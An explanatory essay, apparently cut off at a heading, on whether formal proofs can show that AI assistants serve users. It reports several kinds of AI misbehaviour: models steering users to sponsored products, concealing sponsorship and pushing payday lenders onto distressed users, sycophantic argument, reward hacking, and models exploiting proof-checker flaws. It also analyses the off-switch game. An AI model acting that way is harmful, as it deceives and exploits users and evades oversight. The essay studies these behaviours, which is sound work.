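# Whether formal verification of AI objectives can establish that a system serves its users

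## What a formal proof says, and the argument from proof to service

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely written requirement in every case the requirement covers. Chip designers routinely use it to find faults in circuits, and software engineers have applied it to operating systems, compilers and cryptographic code. Some AI researchers propose extending it to the goals and limits of AI systems. They would state mathematically what a system must do, or must never do, and then prove that the system complies. Whether such a proof could show that the system serves its users depends on what a proof establishes, which is easiest to see in ordinary software.

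A specification is a precisely written requirement that describes what a program must do and usually leaves open how the program does it. A proof is a chain of logical steps that starts from the definitions of the program and the specification and ends with the statement that the program meets the specification on every input. A proof checker is a small program that reads the chain and accepts it only if every step is valid. People write most such proofs in Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, which each have a proof checker at their core.

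### A sorting program

A first specification for a program that sorts lists of numbers might require the output to be in order, meaning that for any two positions, the number at the earlier one is no larger than the number at the later one. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. A proof checker would immediately accept a proof that the program meets it.

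The specification must also require every number to occur in the output as often as it occurs in the input. Requiring only that the output cont​ain "the same items" is not exact enough, because a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 has kept the same items in a loose sense. Together with the ordering requirement, the exact version leaves one right answer for each list. If the specification constrains only what the program returns, a program that runs forever still satisfies it, because it returns nothing. The specification must therefore also require the program to finish.

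Suppose the program works by insertion. It sets the first number aside, sorts the rest by the same method, and puts the number back in front of the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof is by induction on the length of the list. An empty list is already in order. If the program sorts every list of *n* numbers correctly, then given *n* + 1 numbers, it sets one aside, sorts the other *n* correctly, and inserts the one it set aside where everything before it is smaller and everything after it is at least as large. The result is in order and contains the same numbers as the original list. The program is therefore correct for lists of length 0, then length 1, and so on for every length. It also finishes, because each round works on a shorter list.

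No amount of testing covers infinitely many lists, and testing can miss faults even in tiny programs. *seL4*, a paper about the operating-system kernel of that name, gives an example; its original version appeared in 2009. A fragment of code divides *x* by *y* if *x* is less than *y*, and divides *y* by *x* otherwise. Testing the pairs (4, 2) and (8, 16) runs every line and takes both branches without an error, but the code divides by zero on (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Anyone trying to prove that it never divides by zero would run into both cases, because neither branch's condition rules out a zero divisor. Testing every input is impractical, since two 32-bit integers make about 18 quintillion pairs.

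Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, distinguishes proof, which is used to support "for all" claims, from testing, which is used to support "there exists" claims. When a test fails, people can inspect and replay the input on which the program went wrong. A proof supports a much stronger claim, but a mistake in any of the underlying definitions can invalidate it.

### What the checker contributes

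Proofs about programs are long and tedious, and people make mistakes in them. A checker tests each step mechanically, so nobody has to trust the proof's author, and the author can be a machine. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs suits language models because the checker rejects nonsense and the model has to try again. The checker could itself contain a bug. The seL4 developers think it extremely unlikely that one would affect their result, since the part of Isabelle that checks proofs is small, and anyone still worried could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines. But Keles notes that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider the possibility that a language model has exploited a flaw in the checker.

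A verifier is any tool or procedure that approves systems against a specification. It is sound if it never approves a system that breaks the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. Neither property is enough alone, since a tool that refuses every system is sound and one that approves every system is complete. The second tool is worse than useless because it also approves systems that break the specification. People who want guarantees therefore insist on soundness and accept incompleteness, so a refusal may mean only that nobody found a proof.

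### What proof has achieved in ordinary software

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so one fault in it can damage anything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel cut down to the bare minimum, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Its developers wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does, a more detailed specification of how the kernel does it, and then the C code. They proved in Isabelle that each layer refines the one above, which means that for every step the lower layer can take, the upper layer permits a matching step. The C code can therefore do nothing the abstract specification rules out. For example, the kernel never crashes, never reads or writes past the end of an array and never hangs inside a call, whatever programs run on top of it, including malicious ones.

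The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and libraries. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that did the work, gives a total of 25 person-years for design, documentation, code and proof. In the last step, from the detailed specification to the C code, the team found 160 bugs, only 16 of them through testing, early use and automatic code analysis. A proof applies to one version of a program. When the team later reworked an existing feature, changing less than 5 percent of the code, updating the proof took about a person-year.

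The developers' proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code were all correct. They said it would "take 7500 lines of C code out of the equation", so that an attacker must look for a flaw in the assumptions or in the specification. They also declined to call the kernel secure for all purposes, because "secure" would first need a definition, which would depend on the application and on the people in the system. Later work has removed some of the assumptions. Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified* lists extensions to start-up and to more hardware platforms, and *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, adds a proof that the compiled binary correctly implements the C code.

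Until 2026, few projects could afford proof at such prices. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partner Theorem, a formal-methods firm, had the language model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running it on machine-generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries, so Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of these tests into specifications that no input causes a crash. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and Rocq's checker checked them. The work took a few weeks.

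EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for each entry point, the proofs show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a single-threaded, self-contained program with a fixed memory budget, running on a RISC-V processor under Linux, and they rely on the project's descriptions of the processor and Linux. They do not establish that the libraries have no other bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, lists threads, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware as risks outside the proofs. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library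 libexpat.

Verifying compiled programs has an advantage over the original seL4 proof, because the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Keles grants this but points out that the descriptions of the processor and of Linux must still be trusted, and that both need checking by other means. The property is also modest. A library that decodes images could return the wrong picture every time and still exit normally, unless the test contains an assertion about the picture. The empty list similarly satisfied "the output is in order".

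Another part of the project met the same limit. Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, along with a proof that it follows a formal account of how Python behaves. The project then used testing to compare the interpreter with CPython, the implementation most people run. OpenNET reports that the results matched for 99.95 percent of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and that known edge cases account for the rest.

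Richer specifications are possible. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the reference code for encryption in the messaging app Signal. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which roughly means that someone who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messaging and leave out other parts of libsignal.

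People now have to apply their judgement to those 26,000 lines. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that proofs are easy to produce, the bottleneck is specifications, models and assumptions. Keles would go further and abolish the phrase "formally verified software", since the only accurate claim is that someone has verified certain properties of a certain thing.

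### Which objective a proof could be about

An AI system is software too, but its central part is a trained model, which no programmer wrote line by line. As a result, "the objective" to be verified could mean three things. Suppose a bank deploys an assistant that recommends savings accounts. Its designers state that it should recommend the account that suits the customer best. That statement, in words or in mathematics, is the written objective. Training adjusts the model to increase a number, perhaps the rating that customers give at the end of the conversation, and this number is the training signal. The result is a network of billions of numerical settings, and whatever goal it pursues, if any, is its learned objective. That goal might be to suit the customer, or it might be to sound reassuring, which also earns good ratings.

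A proof can be about the written objective once someone has put it into mathematics. Such a proof usually shows how an agent that perfectly maximised the objective would behave. The theorem is true whether or not anyone has built that agent, so on its own it gives no information about the bank's network. A proof can also be about the training signal. The scoring code is an ordinary program, so one can prove that it computes the intended score, but this doesn't guarantee that the trained network will pursue that score.

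The learned objective is the hard case because nobody has written it down, and a theorem about it would need a mathematical definition of what it means for a network to pursue a goal. The network's behaviour is easier to prove things about, because its settings define a function from inputs to outputs, and researchers have methods for proving that such a function never gives certain outputs. Such a proof does not show what goal the network pursues, and it covers only behaviour that someone has managed to specify. A company that announces a proof about its AI's objective could therefore mean any of several theorems, and proving one does not by itself establish another.

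### Four premises

Theorems in this field have a common form. They concern three written items: a description of the system (*S*), a set of assumptions about its surroundings (*E*) and a specification (*Φ*). The theorem is that *S* satisfies *Φ* in every environment that *E* allows. To get from there to a claim about real customers and a real product, one needs four premises:

- **P1.** The specification says what serving users means.
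- **P2.** The proof's assumptions about the world and people hold.
- **P3.** The trained system satisfies the specification, given those assumptions.
- **P4.** The system in use is the one that the proof is about.

Therefore, the system in use serves its users.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all four premises must accept the conclusion. P1 can be somewhat weaker than it looks. Any system that meets the specification must serve people, but the specification need not capture every way of serving them. A narrower specification, such as "never reveals a customer's balance to a third party", supports only a narrower conclusion.

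Each premise can fail while the other three hold. If the bank's specification requires the account with the highest interest rate, a customer who needs the money next month may get one that locks it away for five years, and P1 is false. P2 is false if the proof assumes that the table of rates is current but the table is a week old. P3 is false if unusual phrasing leads the network to recommend an account that the specification forbids. P4 is false if the bank, as the assistant's operator, later adds a hidden instruction to favour its own products, because the customer is then using a system that the proof does not cover. The assistant may still serve its users well in any of these cases, but the proof no longer gives them a reason to believe that it does.

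A proof checker bears only on P3. It confirms that *Φ* follows from the written descriptions of *S* and *E*, but it cannot check those descriptions against the network, the bank or the customers. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each of the four premises a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all four are true is then about 66 percent. A machine-checked proof that makes P3 certain raises this to about 73 percent. Further work on the proof cannot raise it any more, because the remaining doubt is about the other three premises.

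All four could also be true of a product whose customers have no good reason to believe any of them. For P3, the natural evidence is a certificate, a record of the proof that someone other than its author can check. A sceptic with the certificate and a checker can verify the reasoning without taking the company's word for it. Companies do not always release everything needed for such a check. Anthropic invited independent verification of its October proofs, but EconoTimes describes the published materials as a selection: proofs for the targets that needed no code changes, specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and trusted components that had not been public before.

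Even a full release would leave most people dependent on experts. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but admits to having no great confidence when someone claims to have formally verified a system. Peer review and the reputations of a few researchers used to give some assurance that the proved properties were not trivial, and Keles guesses that AI has since increased the amount of "formally verified software" a thousandfold. The bank's customer is in an even weaker position, because she would have to read a specification in a formal language to judge P1 and would need evidence about what is running on the bank's servers to judge P4.

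## What it means for an AI system to serve its users

To judge P1, the premise that a specification expresses what serving users means, we need an account of what serving them is. Several accounts exist, and they have different implications in ordinary cases. Suppose an online marketplace operates a shopping assistant and has added an instruction, hidden from users, to favour partner sellers, which pay the marketplace a commission. A user named Dana asks the assistant for a record player.

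### From instructions to values

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things designers could make a system follow: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values.

A system that follows instructions takes them literally. If Dana asks for the cheapest record player under $500, it could buy her a plastic toy for $12. Gabriel compares this literalism to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. In a real case, researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it circled endlessly, scoring well without finishing the race. A system that followed Dana's intentions would work out that she wants a machine that plays records, which requires a good grasp of language and of what people usually leave unsaid.

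Intentions can differ from revealed preferences, which are the preferences that someone's behaviour shows. Dana may intend to buy something plain, although over the past year she has nearly always bought the flashiest model. Behaviour is convenient evidence because the system already has it and can act without asking. But as Gabriel points out, many different goals would explain the same behaviour. A taste for flashy things would explain Dana's purchases, but a habit of buying whatever the marketplace lists first would explain them just as well. If it is only a habit, the operator's ranking has produced the evidence about what she wants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly points out that people click on links that do them no good and do not reflect their values.

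Informed preferences are those a person would have if she were rational and knew the facts. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a case where they differ from revealed preferences. A user wants an item for less than $500. The assistant finds it at $450 and at $425, and chooses the $450 offer because the assistant's company has a deal with that seller. If this happens to Dana, her purchase shows only that she would rather have the record player than keep $450. She would have paid $425 if she had known about the other offer.

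Even a well-informed preference can be bad for the person who has it. Dana may know that she can't afford a record player and what the loan will cost her, but still want to buy the player. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any aim, including self-harm. A system that served Dana's interests would do what is objectively best for her. Gabriel's list of what makes a life go well includes health, security, education, relationships and autonomy. Including autonomy makes the list awkward to apply, since an assistant that refused to sell Dana anything she might regret would reduce her autonomy.

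Assistants that favour what users already want are easy to find. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people discussed decisions in 30 domains with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise arguments for the user's initial leaning than arguments against it, so it chose arguments partly by whether the user would welcome them. The figure doesn't show how many people got bad advice, because some of their leanings were presumably right.

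Finally, something can be in Dana's interest and still be wrong, as buying a stolen record player for $50 might be. A system that followed values would do what is morally right by the standards of a person or a society, so it would not buy the record player. But someone has to choose those standards. Riedl and Desai imagine an assistant that passes over the cheapest seller for a more expensive one committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause the assistant was trained to favour. Many people would admire the choice, but the user has paid extra for a value that the developer selected.

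Gabriel prefers principles that combine several of these goals, for example by letting people direct a system as they like within limits that protect others. The assistant followed Dana's instruction exactly, but the $450 purchase was wrong under every account that looks beyond her words and her past purchases, so we can see the problem without settling the whole question.

### Loyalty

Riedl and Desai call this the agentic loyalty problem. AI companies commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the assistant seems to meet all three standards, because Dana got what she asked for within her budget. But a human agent who did the same would have breached the legal duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai conclude that developers should train shopping agents to be loyal to the user, except where that would break the law.

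In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call a system loyal to the degree that its designers have minimised conflicts of interest, made the remaining ones transparent and put users' interests first. They ask designers to remove clear conflicts, such as recommendations that earn the company money, and to tell users prominently about any that remain. They also want users or auditors to be able to see what goals the system pursues. They consider disclosure alone insufficient, because a company that may keep any conflict it declares will tend to bury the declaration in terms of use that nobody reads, or the notices will become so common that people dismiss them, as they do with website privacy notices.

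Aguirre and colleagues say that a loyal system would ideally learn the user's values from revealed preferences, which raises the same problem as Dana's purchase history. They also discuss an objection from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In his example, a user has promised the same evening to his wife, for their twentieth anniversary, and to a visiting secretary-general, so his devoted assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues answer that a truly loyal assistant would reflect the user's own regard for other people, subject to a required minimum. They admit that this does little about users who have no such regard.

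In law, an agent agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) lists what an agent's duty of loyalty forbids under American common law. An agent may not profit from transactions made for the principal, help the other side in them, compete with the principal or assist competitors, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. A human shopper who took a commission for steering Dana to a partner seller would break the rule against profiting, and probably the rule against helping the other side.

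The assistant can't break these rules, because the law reserves the role of agent for people, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and obligations. Fines and lost fees also do little to motivate software. Any duty would have to fall on the companies that build and operate the assistant, and the extent of their duties is unsettled. Kolt nevertheless thinks the legal duty addresses two real problems. Users may not know that a conflict exists, and they can't write instructions for every way in which an assistant might act against them. The remedies Kolt discusses include a duty to disclose conflicts, a duty of confidentiality and a presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to explain how its actions promote the user's interests.

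The marketplace's hidden instruction is in the system prompt, text that an operator puts before every conversation. In its published rules of February 2025, as Riedl and Desai describe them, OpenAI told models to obey the platform first, then the developer and then the user. It also approved of an assistant declining to discuss a competitor's product and offering its own company's instead. Riedl and Desai accept this when the assistant represents the seller, as a shop's sales staff do, but they object when a platform offers an assistant as the user's own shopper and secretly instructs it to prefer certain sellers.

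### A general duty and rules that someone can check

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) turns the legal duty into a design procedure. A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act with loyalty and care towards a person who depends on them, as doctors, lawyers and trustees must. For the shopping assistant, the designer would first establish what activity the system takes part in and which laws govern it. The marketplace would then have to choose Dana, not the sellers, as the assistant's principal, meaning the person it works for. After that, the designer would begin the technical work by assessing the principal's best interests, perhaps with a model learned from data, and combining those interests if there are several principals. Loyalty then means aligning the system with these interests, and care means following the field's good practice while doing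 so.

The law states the duties of loyalty and care broadly because no contract can foresee everything a more knowledgeable party might do to a weaker one. Courts then work out narrower subsidiary duties for each profession. A trustee's duty of care, for example, includes the prudent investor rule, which ties the management of a trust's money to modern portfolio theory. For AI assistants, Benthall and Shekman draw four possible subsidiary duties from the proposals of Aguirre and colleagues: to have no conflicts of interest, to make the system's objective transparent, to indicate potential conflicts clearly, and to ask for the user's input when needed.

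A formal proof needs a requirement fixed in advance, whereas the general duty gets much of its content afterwards, when a court looks at what an agent actually did. Suppose the marketplace proves that commissions never affect the order of its search results, and then has the assistant leave out rival sellers' generous return policies. It has kept the rule and the proof is still correct, but a court could find that it had broken the general duty. More subsidiary rules would narrow the gap, but people would have to think of each trick before they could write a rule against it.

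### Assistants with a sponsor

Dana's problem is no longer hypothetical. OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. They appear on its free and low-cost tiers, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines the audience of those tiers. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, runs auctions and serves sponsored placements. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. Advice that a sponsor has biased is different from an advertisement that people can recognise, and researchers have tested such advice in experiments.

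In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the job of booking flights for a company that earned a commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not order them to. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or another at a little over half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user.

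Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended it to 64 percent of users whose details suggested privilege and 49 percent of those whose details suggested disadvantage. A model can put the user first in its recommendations and still not disclose a conflict of interest. Claude 4.5 Opus seldom chose the sponsored flight, but in a related test it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98 percent of the time. The companies behind these models have since released newer ones.

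The models did follow their operator's suggestion, which is why the written objective has to say whose suggestions take priority. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. They found that users can sometimes override the operator's suggestion by first asking for a neutral comparison table. This request reduced the rate at which the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight from 46.9 percent to 1.0 percent, and the rate for the OpenAI models from 53 percent to zero. The models were therefore able to compare the flights fairly, but users had to know to ask them to.

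The result was worse in another of their tests, in which a user described being in financial distress and the system prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high cost. The two OpenAI models promoted one in all 200 trials, and the ten open-weight models did so in 958 out of 1,000. The researchers counted these promotions with a keyword search, which they estimate overcounts by less than 2 percent. They don't expect price comparison or better-informed users to solve this problem, which leaves the models' safety training as the remaining option.

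*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether biased advice changes what people do. In the study, 2,012 people who often read e-books each chose one to receive. The researchers secretly picked a random fifth of the catalogue to be "sponsored". The table shows the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and how accurately they identified afterwards the books the system had promoted.

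| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

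Chance alone would give about 20 percent in the middle column. The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 percent was not statistically significant, so there is little sign that the warning and the labels protected anyone. This supports Aguirre and colleagues' doubts about disclosure. It also counts against a specification that requires only a label, because a system could meet it in every case and still steer most of its users.

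### Users who disagree, and users who change

Now suppose Dana shares a flat with Ben and Carla, and all three ask the assistant to choose a vacuum cleaner. They rank a cheap one, a quiet one and a durable one as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | cheap | quiet | durable |
| Ben | quiet | durable | cheap |
| Carla | durable | cheap | quiet |

Suppose an AI assistant has to buy one of three items for flatmates Ben, Carla and Dana. Dana and Carla prefer the cheap one to the quiet one, Dana and Ben prefer the quiet one to the durable one, and Ben and Carla prefer the durable one to the cheap one. Whichever item the assistant buys, two of the three flatmates would have preferred the same alternative. So no system that has to buy one of the three can meet the specification "never buy an item if most of the household prefers another one on the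 list", even though that rule may look like common sense.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Suppose also that it places one option above another whenever everybody does, and compares any two options only by how people rank those two. Such a rule must always follow the strict preferences of one particular person. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites work by Eckersley that applies such impossibility results to AI objectives. It also cites work by Ge and colleagues showing that standard ways of combining people's preferences into a training signal can violate basic consistency requirements.

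An assistant can still serve a household despite these results, but somebody has to give up one of the conditions, for instance by letting the flatmates take turns or by counting how strongly each of them feels. The law already deals with such conflicts. Benthall and Shekman explain that a trustee with several beneficiaries has a duty of impartiality, which allows unequal treatment but forbids the trustee to let self-interest or favouritism influence how the beneficiaries' interests are balanced. Under such a duty, the assistant could settle the vacuum-cleaner question by drawing lots, but not by checking which seller pays a commission.

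Preferences also change, and a system can cause the change. Suppose Dana would at first get 8 points of satisfaction from a plain record player and 5 from a flashy one, but after a good sales talk she would get 4 from the plain one and 9 from the flashy one. The assistant should buy the plain one according to her earlier preferences and the flashy one according to her later preferences. If the assistant is trained on how satisfied she says she is at the end, it scores 9 for persuading her and buying the flashy one, but only 8 for buying what she originally wanted. Training would then reward persuasion that nobody asked for.

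An AI system's actions can alter the standard by which people later judge it. Großmann calls this "performative target shift" and cites a 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues on reward functions that change and that AI systems can influence. Something similar may have happened in the book experiment. After choosing, participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. The chatbot may have given these people a real interest in the book, or they may not have cared enough to change their minds. Judging by their later choices, most of those who had kept their books had nothing to complain about, even though the chatbot had diverted many of them from what they would have picked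 without the sales talk.

Großmann uses such difficulties to argue that alignment has no well-defined target. People's values differ, conflict and shift, and if one judges a system by its outcomes, almost any bad result can count as misalignment afterward. He considers a reply from Gabriel and Keeling, who accept that people disagree about values and propose aligning AI with principles that result from a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. That criticism is fair, but a process can be easier to agree on and to specify. Flatmates who can't agree on a vacuum cleaner can often agree to draw lots, and a rule for drawing lots is easy to write down exactly. It is harder to settle who can legitimately choose the rules for a product with millions of users.

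A fair process doesn't answer Großmann's other argument, that systems which are each aligned can do harm together. If every user's assistant reserves tables at three restaurants so that its user can decide later, the restaurants fill up with bookings that nobody will use, and everyone finds it harder to get a table. Großmann also cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Groups of these models met business goals better than single models did, but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that none of the experiments he cites shows that the individual systems were perfectly aligned, so the evidence for the general claim is suggestive at best. The restaurant case needs no experiment, however. A proof that one assistant is aligned with one user does not cover it unless the specification also mentions other people and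 the assumptions describe what their assistants do.

### What someone could write as a specification

Some parts of service are easy to write formally today, such as Dana's $500 limit. Another is a rule against buying an offer when the catalogue lists the identical item for less on the same terms, which would already rule out the $450 purchase.

A rule against hidden payments takes more care. Let *q* be the user's request, *c* the catalogue and *p* everything the marketplace's commercial deals add, including the hidden instruction. Let *R*(*q*, *c*, *p*) be the ranking that the assistant shows, and let 0 stand for no deals at all. The specification could then say:

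For every *q*, *c* and *p*, either *R*(*q*, *c*, *p*) = *R*(*q*, *c*, 0), or the reply tells the user that payments affected the ranking.

The rule compares what Dana sees with what she would have seen if nobody had paid. Any random choices the assistant makes must be the same in both cases. The definitions need as much care as those for the sorting program. "The reply" must mean the text that reaches the user. In an early version of the experiment by Maier and colleagues, an AI judge also read the models' private reasoning and counted a mention of sponsors there as disclosure. The measured rate of concealment was 3 percent. In the final version, where the judge saw only the text meant for the user, the rate averaged 72 percent for the ten open-weight models and 69 percent for the two OpenAI models. The marketplace could also evade the rule by entering its commissions in the catalogue as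 "quality scores". An assistant that always ranks products alphabetically would satisfy the rule but be of little use to anyone.

Defining service by a user's intentions or by her preferences, whether revealed or informed, requires a model of the user. A specification can say that the assistant must choose the item with the highest expected value for Dana, but "value for Dana" has to be a mathematical function that somebody has supplied or a machine has learned. A proof would then show that the assistant maximizes the expected value of that function. In an assistance game, the machine is uncertain about what the person wants, but it still needs a model of how her behaviour relates to her wishes. A requirement that users understand a disclosure also needs a model of the user, because understanding depends on the user's mind as well as on what is on the screen.

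Nobody has written a formal specification of a person's interests, the right values or the general duty of loyalty. Parts of them could be specified. For example, a rule could ban a system from recommending payday lenders to users who say they are in debt, if someone defines "payday lender" and a model can recognise when a user says this. Kolt remarks that translating the duty of loyalty for AI agents is, on some level, the alignment problem.

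## Objectives defined by what the user wants

Since nobody can write down a function for what a person values, Stuart Russell proposes that designers leave it unspecified. In his programme for "provably beneficial" AI, a machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machine starts out uncertain about what these are and learns about them from what people do. Russell contrasts this with the usual way of building AI, in which designers fix an objective and the machine pursues it even if they specified it wrongly. "Provably" refers to theorems about how a machine built on Russell's approach would behave. The best known is about whether it would let a person switch it off.

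### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) formalizes the idea as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. The state of the world changes depending on both players' actions and on chance. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*) assigns a number to each combination of state *s*, human action *a*ᴴ and robot action *a*ᴿ, and the parameter *θ* represents what the human wants. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows *θ*. The robot starts with a probability for each possible *θ* and updates these probabilities as it observes the human.

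The theorems are about an optimal policy pair, one rule of behaviour for the human and one for the robot that together give the highest expected total reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always such a pair in which the robot's choices depend only on the current state and its current probabilities for *θ*. They warn that finding this pair is not the same as solving the game in practice. The pair is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human found out what she wanted, which real users and machines cannot do.

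In one of their examples, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that assumes she is choosing this way would infer from two staples that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, and the robot infers that she is almost indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1, so her best policy includes teaching the robot her preferences, which works only if the robot interprets her choice as an attempt to teach it.

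The designers of such a machine do not have to say what Dana wants, but they must supply the range of things she might want, a starting probability for each, and a model of how her wishes affect her behaviour. P1, the premise that the specification defines what serving users means, now depends on all three.

### The off-switch result

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't achieve the objective afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study whether uncertainty about the objective removes this reason.

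Suppose Dana's assistant has found a used record player that she could not return. Buying it is worth +10 to her if she would like it and −20 if she would not, and the assistant estimates a 0.6 probability that she would like it. The assistant can buy the record player without giving her a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let her either allow the purchase or switch the assistant off.

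- Buying at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to Dana, if she always judges correctly, is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The assistant does best by deferring, because Dana stops exactly the purchases that would be bad for her. In general, let *U* be the value of the action to the user. Deferring to a user who judges correctly yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)]. The best the machine can do alone is max(E[*U*], 0), which is never larger. Deferring is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

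Suppose Dana gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. She allows a good purchase with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*. This value falls to zero at *e* = 3/7, or about 43 percent. If she errs more often than that, the assistant does better by switching itself off. At *e* = 1/2, where her answers are no better than coin tosses, deferring is worth −1.

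The assistant tolerates fewer errors as it becomes more confident. In the table, the payoffs stay the same and only the probability the assistant assigns to Dana liking the record player changes.

| Probability that she would like it | Best option without asking | Value of deferring if she never errs | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | switch off, worth 0 | 6 | 43% |
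| 90% | buy, worth 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | buy, worth 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | buy, worth 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the lower three rows, an assistant that stops deferring goes ahead with the purchase. At 100 percent, it gains nothing by asking even if Dana never errs, and any chance that she errs is a reason not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that deferring is optimal for a machine that is certain of the user's preferences only if the user is perfectly rational. They think a machine is sometimes right not to defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

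They also study a user who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to defer is

Δ = *σ*² E[π′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the user is to allow an action when its value rises slightly, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The incentive is larger when the machine is uncertain and the user is discerning, and smaller when the machine has a strong opinion about the action. Designers can't just maximize the machine's uncertainty, because the machine would then be of little use. It creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

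### What the theorem assumes

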